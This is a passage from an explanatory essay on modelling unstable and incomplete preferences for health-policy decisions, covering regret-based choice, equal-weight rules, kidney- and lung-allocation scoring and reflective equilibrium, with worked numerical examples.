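Son and colleagues also found that discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same, partly because they had about 100 comparisons for each time step. Discounting equal batches of answers leaves about (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) batches' worth of information. With γ at 0.95, that is 39 batches, or nearly 4,000 comparisons, which is still plenty. A person who answers 60 questions in each of ten sessions provides far less data. If an analyst counts each session half as much as the next, the ten sessions provide only as much information as three, and if the person's values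 never changed, this loss has no benefit.

Discounting is worse for the respondent with two moods, because the recommended policy depends on her mood in the last session. Suppose her moods alternate from session to session and the analyst again gives each session half the weight of the next. If the last session falls in her life-years mood, the fitted weight will be about 0.61 and the model will recommend A. If it falls in the other mood, the fitted weight will be about 0.39 and the model will recommend B.

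Even a lasting change in one direction does not establish that later answers deserve more weight. The participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues who came to rely on fewer attributes may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers do deserve more weight. If they were getting tired, their earlier answers deserve more, and discounting older answers would favour the less reliable ones. Keswani and colleagues recommend giving recent answers more weight when people have changed their values for good reason, using methods that tolerate wrong labels when the variation is random, and asking more questions when people are still forming their preferences. An analyst has to know which of these cases applies before choosing a method, and can rarely tell from choices alone.

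### Which variation to respect

Suppose the authority has all the data it could want about one respondent, a nurse. She gives life-years a weight of 0.9 on days when she has worked on a ward and 0.1 on her days off. A model with two weights and her work schedule predicts her answers almost perfectly. If the ward reminds her what a lost year of life means, the authority should trust the answers she gives after work. If it leaves her too upset to think about the people still waiting, the authority should wait for her day off. The model would predict her answers equally well in either case, so the authority can't use its accuracy to decide which answers to trust.

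More answers of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because both imply the same choices. Loomes and Pogrebna say they are "agnostic" about what counts as a true preference, and treat choices as the standard in their analysis only because most theories of decision-making start from choices. The authority has to pick a policy, so it can't leave the question open as an experimenter can. It could start by telling the nurse about the pattern and asking which of her answers she stands by.

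## How can a model represent someone who has not made up their mind?

If the authority asks the nurse which of her answers she stands by, she may reply that she doesn't know. She cares about both life-years and fairness, but has never settled how much of one she would give up for the other. An analyst who fits a weighted sum has to give her a weight anyway. The analyst could instead record the comparisons she can make and leave the rest open. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are unranked rather than judged equally good.

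Someone who has not made up her mind is easy to mistake for someone who is indifferent, since neither has a favourite. The small-improvement test distinguishes them. Suppose she cannot choose between policy A, which scores 10 on life-years and 0 on fairness, and policy B, which scores 0 on life-years and 10 on fairness. The authority then offers A+, which is A plus half a point of fairness, and she prefers it to A. If A and B were equally good to her, she would also have to prefer A+ to B. If she still cannot choose between A+ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B.

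Her choices alone will not show whether she has made up her mind. If her weight were exactly 0.5, the authority's Bradley–Terry model would predict that she picks A over B 50% of the time and A+ over B 53% of the time. A forced choice therefore provides very little evidence either way, so the analyst has to let her say that she can't choose.

### A set of weights instead of one

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of expected utility theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. He considered completeness the most questionable of the theory's axioms, even as an ideal of rationality.

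A single value function can respect every comparison such a person makes, but it will also rank the pairs she left open. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of functions can represent her preferences without adding anything. If her preferences between lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, then under a technical condition on the prizes there is a set of utility functions such that:

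X is at least as good as Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in the set

Suppose the nurse accepts any weight on life-years from 0.3 to 0.7, and no others. Each weight gives one function. Policy A is worth 3 points at a weight of 0.3 and 7 points at 0.7, B is worth 7 and 3, and the compromise C is worth 6 at every weight. None of the three scores higher than another at every weight, so they are unranked relative to each other. The earlier policy D, which scores 5 on both attributes, is worth less than C at every weight, so C ranks above it. A+ ranks above A but not above B, just as in the small-improvement test.

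The analyst only has to check the two ends of the range, 0.3 and 0.7. Each option's value changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so an option that is better at both ends is better everywhere between them. This also means that different sets can represent the same preferences, though Dubra and colleagues show in what sense the set is unique. The mathematics is harder in general, and Aumann (1964) had to correct one of his own theorems, which does not hold under the conditions he first gave. It does hold when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as the two end weights do here.

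### Keeping the comparisons that no question reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, derive a similar structure from choices alone. They rank X above Y if the person unambiguously chooses X over Y, meaning that she never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the wording, order or occasion.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10 for a bottle of wine after seeing a low number and up to $20 after seeing a high one. She always buys it at $8 and never buys it at $25, so buying ranks above not buying at $8 and below it at $25. At $18 her decision depends on which number she saw, so buying and not buying are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if her choices under each anchor maximise some utility function, and she could face any set of options under any anchor, their relation ranks one option above another exactly when it has higher utility under every one of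 those functions.

The relation cannot be circular. Suppose it ranked X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. If she were offered all three, each would have another ranked above it, so she could not pick any of them, but she has to pick one. Birnbaum's student with the circular preferences would face this problem if he saw his three gambles together. If he picked X, then X would still rank above Y, and Y above Z, but X and Z would be unranked.

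Bernheim and Rangel also show that any relation that ranks more pairs than this one must sometimes overrule a choice. Because this relation never does, a single contrary answer leaves a pair unranked. In the second kidney study, people saw each easy pair up to 20 times and gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. If slips were spread evenly, about 18% of people would slip at least once in 20 answers about an easy pair, and that pair would be unranked for them. The more often the researchers asked, the more pairs would be unranked. The Israeli road-safety programmes would also be unranked for anyone who favoured one when choosing and the other when matching.

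Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that conflicts across all conceivable situations could make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide." They therefore let the analyst exclude some choices, such as those made under confusing or manipulative conditions. This restores some of the rankings, but the analyst needs a reason for excluding one answer and keeping another. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for modelling how people choose. If a shopper picks the first jam on a list because she stopped reading there, her choice is poor evidence that she prefers that jam to the last one. An analyst who models how she chose can discount the choice, but the model has to be right.

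Unlike preference purification, Bernheim and Rangel's framework doesn't assume a hidden, consistent preference. On behalf of economists who want to avoid paternalism, Thoma (2021) defends the framework against Robert Sugden's criticism.

### People who say they are not sure

Experimenters have measured indecision by giving people more than two possible answers. In *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Butler and Loomes (2007) used two bets, a 70% chance of A$24 and a 25% chance of A$80. Participants compared each bet with a series of sums of money and said whether their preference was definite or unsure.

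For the long shot, people were typically unsure from 15–20% of the way up the scale to just over 40%. For the likely bet, they were unsure from between a third and a half of the way up to 60–80%. If each scale ended at the bet's prize, these ranges were roughly $12–16 to $32 for the long shot and $8–12 to $14–19 for the likely bet. Someone who picks a price from each range will usually price the long shot higher, even if she would choose the likely bet. Butler and Loomes concluded that imprecision could account for preference reversals, including an opposite kind that appeared when people answered in probabilities instead of money.

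Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, asked whether these unsure ranges are meaningful. They gave 82 people tables comparing a lottery with increasing sums of money. For a lottery with a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, a participant might be sure she prefers the lottery to £23 and sure she prefers £27 to the lottery, but unsure about the amounts in between. On average, 87% of participants reported an unsure range for a given lottery. When they valued 14 of the lotteries again later in the session, the ranges had not systematically shrunk or grown, so practice had not made participants more certain. People's stated values also varied more between the two valuations when the lottery had a wider unsure range.

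However, participants weren't paid for reporting their ranges accurately, and the table may account for part of the ranges' width. In one series of lotteries with the same average payoff, the range took up 25–27% of the gap between the two prizes, whether that gap was £4 or £24. Each table ran from the lower prize to the higher one, so people may have marked off about a quarter of whatever table they saw. This can't fully explain the widths, because the share fell to about 15% for lotteries whose outcome was nearly certain. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, also found unsure ranges of 21–28% of the possible answers, and argued that imprecision explains other departures from expected utility theory. But Cubitt and colleagues found little sign that people with wider ranges departed from the theory more often.

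In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) let 175 participants either pay 0.10 yuan to pick an option or have a computer pick at random for free. Of these, 77.7% left at least one choice to the computer. Someone who knows exactly what a bet is worth to her might do this too, but only when the options are very close in value. Random selection costs her half the difference in value on average, so she should pay whenever the difference exceeds 0.20 yuan. She would therefore leave choices to the computer over a range at most 0.40 yuan wide. The average ranges were 1.35 yuan for the likely bet and 4.74 yuan for the long shot.

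But indecision did not explain these participants' preference reversals. For 119 people, the ranges for the two bets did not overlap, so they should have had a clear favourite. Yet 60 of them switched between the bets when they faced the same direct choice nine times. When Shi and colleagues simulated people who applied the same imprecise preferences to choices and valuations, 10–25% reversed, compared with 47.5% of the real participants. A set of weights can represent an undecided person, but it doesn't reconcile her choices with the prices she states.

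### Letting people toss a coin for a kidney

In moral choices, refusing to decide may express a view. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
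|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers ignored | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers split equally | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin-flip answers reproduces the forced vote. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 70% of the time when forced to choose. So they leaned towards one patient, but apparently didn't think that should decide who got the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when it was an option.

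A larger study tested possible reasons for indecision in 106 people who chose the coin at least once in 40 comparisons. The researchers fitted several models to half of each person's answers. In one model, people are undecided when the patients' values are close. In others, they are undecided when the values are far apart, when both patients have a low value, or when both have a high value. In a fifth, they decide only if one patient is sufficiently better on every attribute.

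The model based on close values fitted best for 29 people, and the model based on two high values for 22. The model that required an advantage on every attribute fitted nobody best. This is evidence against the most extreme incompleteness, in which people accept no trade-offs, but the researchers did not test a limited range of weights like the nurse's. The differences were also small. On the other half of the answers, the close-values model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for a standard model and 33% for guessing among three answers. A neural network fitted 30 people best but typically did worse than guessing on new answers.

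### Choosing a policy from a range of weights

The authority may still have to choose a policy for someone with a range of weights. One approach is to look at how badly each choice could turn out. The regret of a policy at a given weight is its shortfall from the best policy at that weight:

regret(a, w) = value of the best policy at w − value of a at w

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Acceptability analysis instead calculates the share of the weights for which each option ranks first. The table shows the results of both for the nurse's range, with all weights between 0.3 and 0.7 treated as equally likely in the last column.

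| Policy | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.7 | Largest regret | Share of weights at which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 25% |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 50% |

C is the minimax regret choice, although it is best for only half the weights. Acceptability analysis also supports C, which ranks first or second at every weight, whereas A and B each rank last for half the range. The analyst can also report the typical weight at which each policy wins, which is 0.65 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.35 for B, and the nurse can consider which is closest to her view. With many attributes, a computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random and counts how often each option wins.

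An analyst can use the same calculation to choose the next question. In robust elicitation, the analyst looks for questions that would most reduce the largest regret, and stops when that regret is small enough. Here, the analyst could first ask whether the nurse would choose A over C. If she would, her weight must be above 0.6, and A is best at every remaining weight. If not, the analyst asks whether she would choose B over C. If she wouldn't, her weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C is best. Two questions are enough to find the best option, and the analyst doesn't need to know her exact weight.

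This efficiency depends on reliable answers. If her true weight is 0.65, A is worth only half a point more than C, and the authority's Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose A only 56% of the time. If she chose C, the analyst would permanently rule out her true weight. The analyst can guard against this by repeating the question or by narrowing the range only partway after each answer.

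The range from 0.3 to 0.7 could describe what the analyst doesn't yet know about the nurse, in which case more questions should narrow it. But she may not have decided on an exact weight. Forcing her to choose between A and C would then produce a narrower range that doesn't reflect her preferences. Cubitt and colleagues found that the ranges over which people were unsure were stable, which suggests that some people are undecided in this way. An analyst should therefore offer "I can't choose" as an answer and not narrow the range when she gives it.

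### What a range costs

The chosen policy can depend as much on the ends of the range as it did on a single weight. If the upper end stays at 0.7 and the lower end rises from 0.3 to 0.55, the largest regret of A falls to 0.5 while that of C stays at 1, so minimax regret picks A. The analyst could take the range from the nurse's own statement, from her fitted weights on different days, or from her answers to different kinds of question. These ranges measure different things, and some of their width may not come from her indecision. A range of daily weights may only reflect estimation error, and a range she marks on a scale may partly reflect the length of the scale.

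The results of treating all weights as equally likely depend on how the analyst expresses the weights. The analyst could also express the nurse's range as the number of points of fairness that one point of life-years is worth, which is w/(1 − w) and runs from 0.43 to 2.33. If all values of this ratio are equally likely, A and C each rank first 44% of the time and B only 12%. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it needs no probabilities.

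But minimax regret favours compromises, sometimes bad ones. Suppose C scored only 4 on both attributes. At every weight, either A or B would be worth at least 5, so C would never be best. Minimax regret would still choose C, because its largest regret would be 3, compared with 4 for A and B. Tossing a coin between A and B would be worth 5 on average at every weight, compared with 4 for C. An authority that uses minimax regret should therefore check whether the chosen policy is best at any weight. Caution makes more sense when an extreme policy could do great and irreversible harm than when the authority can correct a mistake next year.

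The regret figures help the authority judge whether asking more questions is worth the delay. With the original policies, learning the nurse's exact weight could improve on C by at most one point, and by a quarter of a point on average if all weights are equally likely. If patients would lose more than that average while the authority investigates, it should adopt C now.

Sometimes no option is clearly safer, and the decision maker needs another way to choose. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *A theory of vague expected utility*, model people who have an incomplete ranking and use rules of thumb when it doesn't decide between the options. Their theory allows circular choices, so an analyst who adopts such rules may reproduce the circularity. A series of choices between unranked options can also leave the decision maker with a worse option than the one they started with. An authority might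 replace C with A one year and A with D the next, because neither option in each pair ranks above the other. It would then have D, which is worse than C at every weight. It can avoid this by refusing any policy that ranks below one it has already given up.

Software that allocates kidneys has to choose a patient before the kidney spoils, but it can do so by tossing a coin. Suppose each of 1,000 kidneys could go to either of two patients who differed only by one drink a week. A program that followed people's forced choices would give all 1,000 to the lighter drinkers, while one that followed the majority's preference for a coin toss would give them about 500.

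## When is a simple, open rule better than the best-fitting model?

If the health authority does not trust its estimate of a respondent's weight, it could choose a weight instead. For example, it might count life-years and fairness equally and publish that decision, along with the weights at which the policy would change. Such a rule ignores most of the survey data, but some of that data is misleading when answers are unstable.

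### How a good fit can mislead

A best-fit model is fitted to all of the respondent's answers, including those she would not give again. With 60 answers, the fitted weight in the authority's example has a standard error of about 0.065, even if her values never change. An equal weight of 0.5 has no sampling error, but it is off by the distance between 0.5 and her true weight. Equal weighting therefore has a lower mean squared error when that distance is smaller than the standard error.

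In the last column of the table, her weight also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she answers every question on the same day.

| Answers | Equal weighting is closer if her constant weight is | Equal weighting is closer if her average weight is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 600 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

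If the weight a person gives an attribute is constant, the fitted model soon outperforms the simple rule as she answers more questions. If that weight varies from day to day, 600 answers collected on one day are hardly better than 60.

Several models can also fit the same answers equally well but make different predictions about new cases. Suppose a respondent answers 60 questions, each a choice between gaining 4 points of life-years and gaining 4 points of fairness, and always picks life-years. Her choices fit a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 on life-years and 0.2 on fairness. They also fit the rule "take more life-years, and look at fairness only to break ties". More questions of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. But for an option that is one point better on life-years and eight points worse on fairness, the rule predicts she will accept, while the weighted sum gives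 a score of −0.8 and predicts she will refuse.

Software will report a weight to three decimal places, such as 0.647, even when the data don't justify that precision. With a standard error of 0.065, the answers show little more than that the weight is probably above a half.

### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a linear model proper if its weights were those that best fit the data, and improper if they came from another source, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal. He put the attributes on a common scale, oriented them so that higher values predicted higher outcomes, and compared the two kinds of model on several prediction problems. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the outcomes, with the fitted weights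 tested on new cases.

| What the models predicted | People in the data | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors' ratings of graduate students | 111 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Graduate students' grades | 90 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Equal weights did better in the two small samples because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. Fitted weights did better with 861 patients, which was enough data to show that some attributes mattered much more than others.

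Equal weights also work because different weights often give similar rankings. Suppose a person weights five attributes in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1. By the geometry used earlier for the kidney models, equal weights would agree with her on about 86% of random comparisons. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, logistic models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 83%. If the two models' errors were independent, each would agree with the person's true weights on about 88%. Fitting a model to a session of 60 answers would then gain only about two percentage points over the equal weights in the example.

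But equal weights would agree with someone who cares about only one of the five attributes on just 65% of comparisons. This matters because the kidney participants with the most stable answers tended to rely on few attributes. Equal weights suit people who draw on many attributes, who were also the hardest to model.

Dawes's result also depends on how the attributes are correlated. Applicants with high test scores tend to have good grades, so almost any positive weights will put the same people near the top. But the authority's policy A is best on life-years and worst on fairness, while B is the reverse, and weights matter most when attributes conflict like this. Dawes could also check his predictions against grades and diagnoses, but no later outcome will show the correct weight on fairness.

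### Counting attributes, or taking the most important first

Some rules need no numerical weights. Tallying counts how many attributes favour each option and ignores the size of each advantage. A lexicographic rule chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and moves to the next attribute only if the options tie.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
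| Equal weights | C | A weight on life-years above 0.6 or below 0.4 |
| Tallying | No decision, since each pair ties 1–1 | Another attribute |
| Life-years first | A | Putting fairness first, which leads to B |

Tallying can also produce circular choices. Suppose X scores 3, 1 and 2 on three attributes, Y scores 2, 3 and 1, and Z scores 1, 2 and 3. X beats Y on two attributes, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A strict lexicographic rule avoids this, but if it ranks life-years first, it accepts any loss of fairness for the smallest gain in life-years. People often soften the rule by ignoring small differences, which can make choices circular again. If a one-point difference in life-years is too small to count, someone may choose B over A and C over B on fairness, then choose A over C because A is two points better on life-years.

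An openly chosen weight allows trade-offs without these problems. The authority could announce that it gives life-years a weight of 0.5, and that any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would lead to the same policy. A resident who would choose 0.55 then has no reason to object to the policy, while one who would choose 0.7 knows she has to argue for a higher weight. Minimax regret also leads to C for the undecided nurse, but the authority must first get a range of weights from her.

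### How people explain their kidney decisions

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out what rules people use (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Participants imagined helping a hospital committee design rules for allocating kidneys, and explained their choices in three comparisons of patients. Two of the comparisons were contested pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

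Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated an attribute in another non-linear way. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some considered waiting time important only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum cannot represent such a threshold, because it gives each extra year the same value. It also cannot represent participants who thought a patient's children mattered only if the patient or the children were young.

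In difficult comparisons, eight people named a single attribute as decisive. Two of them judged the same pair and chose different patients, one based on years of life gained and the other on time on the waiting list. Four people gave the patients points. One gave three to Patient A, for dependents, life gained and normal weight, and two to Patient B, for working hours and waiting time. She then added that dependents and life gained counted for more.

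During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One first said that working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their decisions. Many thought assigning weights came closest to what they did, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much.

These explanations may not describe how the participants decided. Interviews favour reasons that are easy to put into words, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect considerations that participants didn't mention. Some participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Each participant made three comparisons, too few to test whether her stated rule predicted her other choices.

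### Editing the attributes, then adding them up

Several of the same researchers designed a model that can learn such rules from choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide a decision into two stages. A person first edits each attribute, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less credit for each extra unit. She then combines the edited values and compares the options:

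P(A over B) = σ([h₁(A₁) − h₁(B₁)] + … + [hₙ(Aₙ) − hₙ(Bₙ)])

Each h is an editing rule that the software learns from her answers, and σ turns the total into a probability. If every h is a straight line and σ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. For someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, h would be 0 for none and the same positive number for one or two.

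Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choice.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | The order of the two options does not affect which one she chooses |
| Weak transitivity | The chances of choosing A over B and B over C determine the chance of choosing A over C |
| Codomain span | For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some alternative against which she would choose it with that probability |
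| Noninteractive compositionality | The effects of changing two attributes separately determine the effect of changing both |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same, except that chosen context attributes can alter how she edits the others |

The first four axioms give the formula above. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets one attribute affect how a person edits another. The paper presents these axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still rule out some plausible preferences, such as those of Birnbaum's traveller choosing between Paris and Rome. The first three axioms lead to the same wrong prediction about her as the Bradley–Terry model.

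For one test, the researchers simulated five people who followed rules from the interviews. The first simulated person gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, however many they have, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 then shifts the difference in points. Suppose Patient A would gain 15 years, has two dependents and has waited three years, while Patient B would gain 10 years, has no dependents and has waited eight. A leads by two points to one, so this simulated person chooses A about 84% of the time.

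The researchers also used real answers from 15 people in Boerstler and colleagues' first study and 40 in the second. They trained each model on 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest.

| Average accuracy | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
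| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly beat logistic regression only on simulated people, who followed the kind of rules it was built to learn. Even there, it did not beat the alternatives on a simulated person who tallied attributes, probably because tallying can produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. With real people there was little room for improvement, because their inconsistent choices on repeated pairs suggest a ceiling on accuracy only slightly above 90%.

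The models still describe the same person differently. For one participant in Study One, the two-stage model indicated that years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression did not show this interaction. The models were 78% and 76% accurate, a difference of two or three answers in a typical test set, so accuracy alone cannot show which description is right. The random split also mixed answers from all sessions, so the results do not show whether a learned rule would still hold on a later day.

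Cousins and colleagues ask whether axioms like theirs describe how people choose or an idealised version of it. A model that rules out circular choices may be a better guide to what someone would endorse, even if it describes her actual choices less accurately.

### Published weights for donated lungs

The United States allocates donated lungs using a composite score whose weights are public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for matching organs to patients, introduced the score in 2023. Each candidate receives a score out of 100, and the candidate with the highest score has priority.

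The first weights came partly from people's choices. According to Valapour, several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis led to weights of 15% for candidate biology, such as blood type, and 20% for patient access, which covers children and past organ donors. The lung committee then asked for further analysis of how different weights on urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. The policy that took effect raised patient access to 25%, so the committee did not simply adopt the elicited weights.

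In November 2025 the network's board raised the weight on placement efficiency, which favours candidates close to the donor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both sets of weights.

| Part of the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | 15 | 14.17 |
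| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Because the weights and formulas are public, anyone can work out at what weight a decision would change. Suppose one candidate earns 60% of the points available for everything except distance, and her hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor. Another earns 50%, and his hospital is 50 miles away. On the new distance scale, she gets 25% of the efficiency points and he gets 98%. With a 10% weight on efficiency, she leads 56.5 to 54.8. The order changes at a weight of about 12%, and at 15% he leads 57.2 to 54.8.

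The minutes of the board's meeting (OPTN (2025)) record evidence of such a limit, from modelling in which deaths on the waiting list rose as the weight on efficiency went above 15%. The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time, but it voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a 15% weight and a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. The board then approved the change by 30 votes to 2.

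Patients' groups have contested the decision. The Lung Transplant Foundation objects that the board bypassed the usual public consultation, and says the committee was unanimously opposed, but the minutes record conditional support for the 15% weight. On OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a public comment page, one person argued that past living donors deserve more than 4.7 points and that survival on the waiting list should keep its 25. People could not easily have made such specific objections to a neural network. But the consultation came after the change. In May, HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, announced that the new weights were in effect and that comments would remain open until 3 July. The emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

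Publishing a rule does not ensure that people follow it. The board acted because organisations were increasingly offering lungs outside the official order, a rise that coincided with the score's introduction. The practice had already declined sharply by the time the board voted. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports early results under the score, with higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but these do not show that the score's weights were the best available.

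For kidneys, the network has planned a similar score since at least 2022, to replace hard boundaries between types of patient. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, so the kidney committee could compare thousands of policies. A commenter in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) asked for an evaluation of whether small differences in score mean anything. In July 2025, HRSA paused all new work on such scores until the network had dealt with out-of-order allocation, according to its *Modernization in Action* (2025). The pause was still tied to that problem in January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

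### What a clear rule can hide

The network's comment page lists the new weight on waiting-list survival for lung candidates as 23.6111. The decimals come from multiplying the previous weight of 25 by 85/90 to make room for the extra efficiency points, not from measuring how much survival matters.

The weights also leave out much of what determines a score. Under the new distance curve, a candidate whose hospital is 400 nautical miles away gets 12.75 of the 15 efficiency points, and one at 1,000 nautical miles gets 3.75. A different curve could change who receives the lungs without changing the 15% weight. The network publishes the curve too, but someone who reads only the table of weights would miss it.

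Even with equal weights, the choice of which attributes to list can also change how much each concern counts. Suppose the health authority divides life-years into total years and healthy years, and each policy scores the same on both as it did on life-years. Counting the three attributes equally gives the two measures of life a combined weight of two-thirds. Policy A then scores 6.7 and beats C, although nobody argued for giving life-years more weight.

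A rule that is easy to read can still be inaccurate. In the study by Cousins and colleagues, decision trees were 7 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the two-stage model on real participants. Logistic regression was almost as accurate as that model and is fairly easy to explain, so its weighted sum may be a better starting point than a decision tree's flowchart.

A rule taken from someone's own explanation has a further weakness, because what people say influenced their choices can differ from the influences found by fitting a model to those choices. The rule may describe how the person likes to explain herself. It may still be acceptable in a tool meant to apply her principles, if she would stand by it after seeing the choices it gets wrong, but it is a poor basis for predicting what she will choose.

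### Choosing between a rule and a fitted model

To compare a simple rule with a detailed model, an analyst can fit the model to the first sessions, set the rule without looking at the last session, held on a later day, and check which better predicts the answers in that session. If the detailed model is better by a useful margin, it has captured a lasting pattern. This is most likely with hundreds of answers spread over several days, when a few attributes dominate or when one attribute changes the importance of another. Prediction may also be all that matters in a film recommender, where a mistake wastes the user's evening.

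The case for a simple rule is stronger when each person gives few answers, most attributes matter about equally, and the same option wins under all plausible weights. It is also stronger when the decision binds people who never took the survey. A patient who loses a place in the queue can dispute a published weight, and the authority can correct it without retraining a model.

For the respondent who chose life-years 46 times out of 60, the fitted weight was about 0.80, more than two standard errors above the threshold of 0.6. Equal weighting would give her C, which is worth two points less to her than A. If she answers similarly on another day, the authority should use the fitted weight, perhaps rounded to "four to one". For the respondent with a fitted weight of 0.65, the weight is less than one standard error above the threshold. The best-fitting model would recommend A, but her answers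 don't reliably show whether A or C is better for her. If the authority has to act before it can question her again, it should choose the weight itself, publish the threshold and take responsibility for the choice.

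## Can reflection turn unstable answers into preferences worth modelling?

The authority could help the respondent find a weight she is willing to stand by, instead of choosing one itself. An analyst would show her where her answers conflict and ask what she wants to change. Philosophers call the goal reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's judgments about cases and her general principles have been adjusted to each other until they fit together.

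Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s to explain how people justify rules of logic. They give up a rule that leads to an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed it. The nurse from the earlier example would start with her judgments about particular patients. She would set aside any she had made in poor conditions, propose a principle that explains the rest, and look for cases where the principle and her judgment disagree. In each conflict she would revise whichever she found less convincing, continuing until none remained.

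The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, the kind that can be used in reflective equilibrium. The person must be well enough informed, must not be frightened or upset, and must not stand to gain or lose from the answer. If working on a ward upset the nurse, Rawls would exclude the answers she gave afterwards, even if she had also learned something there.

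Rawls would also discard judgments that people make with hesitation. A modeller would then lose useful data, because people hesitate over close calls, which provide the most information about their weights. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects to this filter with an example. Two principles each give a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone agrees with the first principle in all ten, but with little confidence, and is certain of one verdict that supports the second. If only confident judgments count, only the second principle has any support. Knight would let her weigh all her judgments, since she will probably give up the weakest during reflection anyway.

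In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from science and philosophy. She may reject most of what she first thought. The nurse might study what happens to patients while they wait, or read arguments about whether waiting gives anyone a claim to treatment. Daniels added that such background beliefs need independent support. If the nurse believes that waiting creates a claim only because she sided with patients who had waited, the belief adds nothing to the case for her principle.

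### Reflection as a calculation

This description leaves open when a principle fits well enough, and how many judgments a person should give up for a simpler one. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered both questions with a score. An agent in their model holds a set of commitments and a theory, which consists of one or more principles. The score of this position is:

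Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

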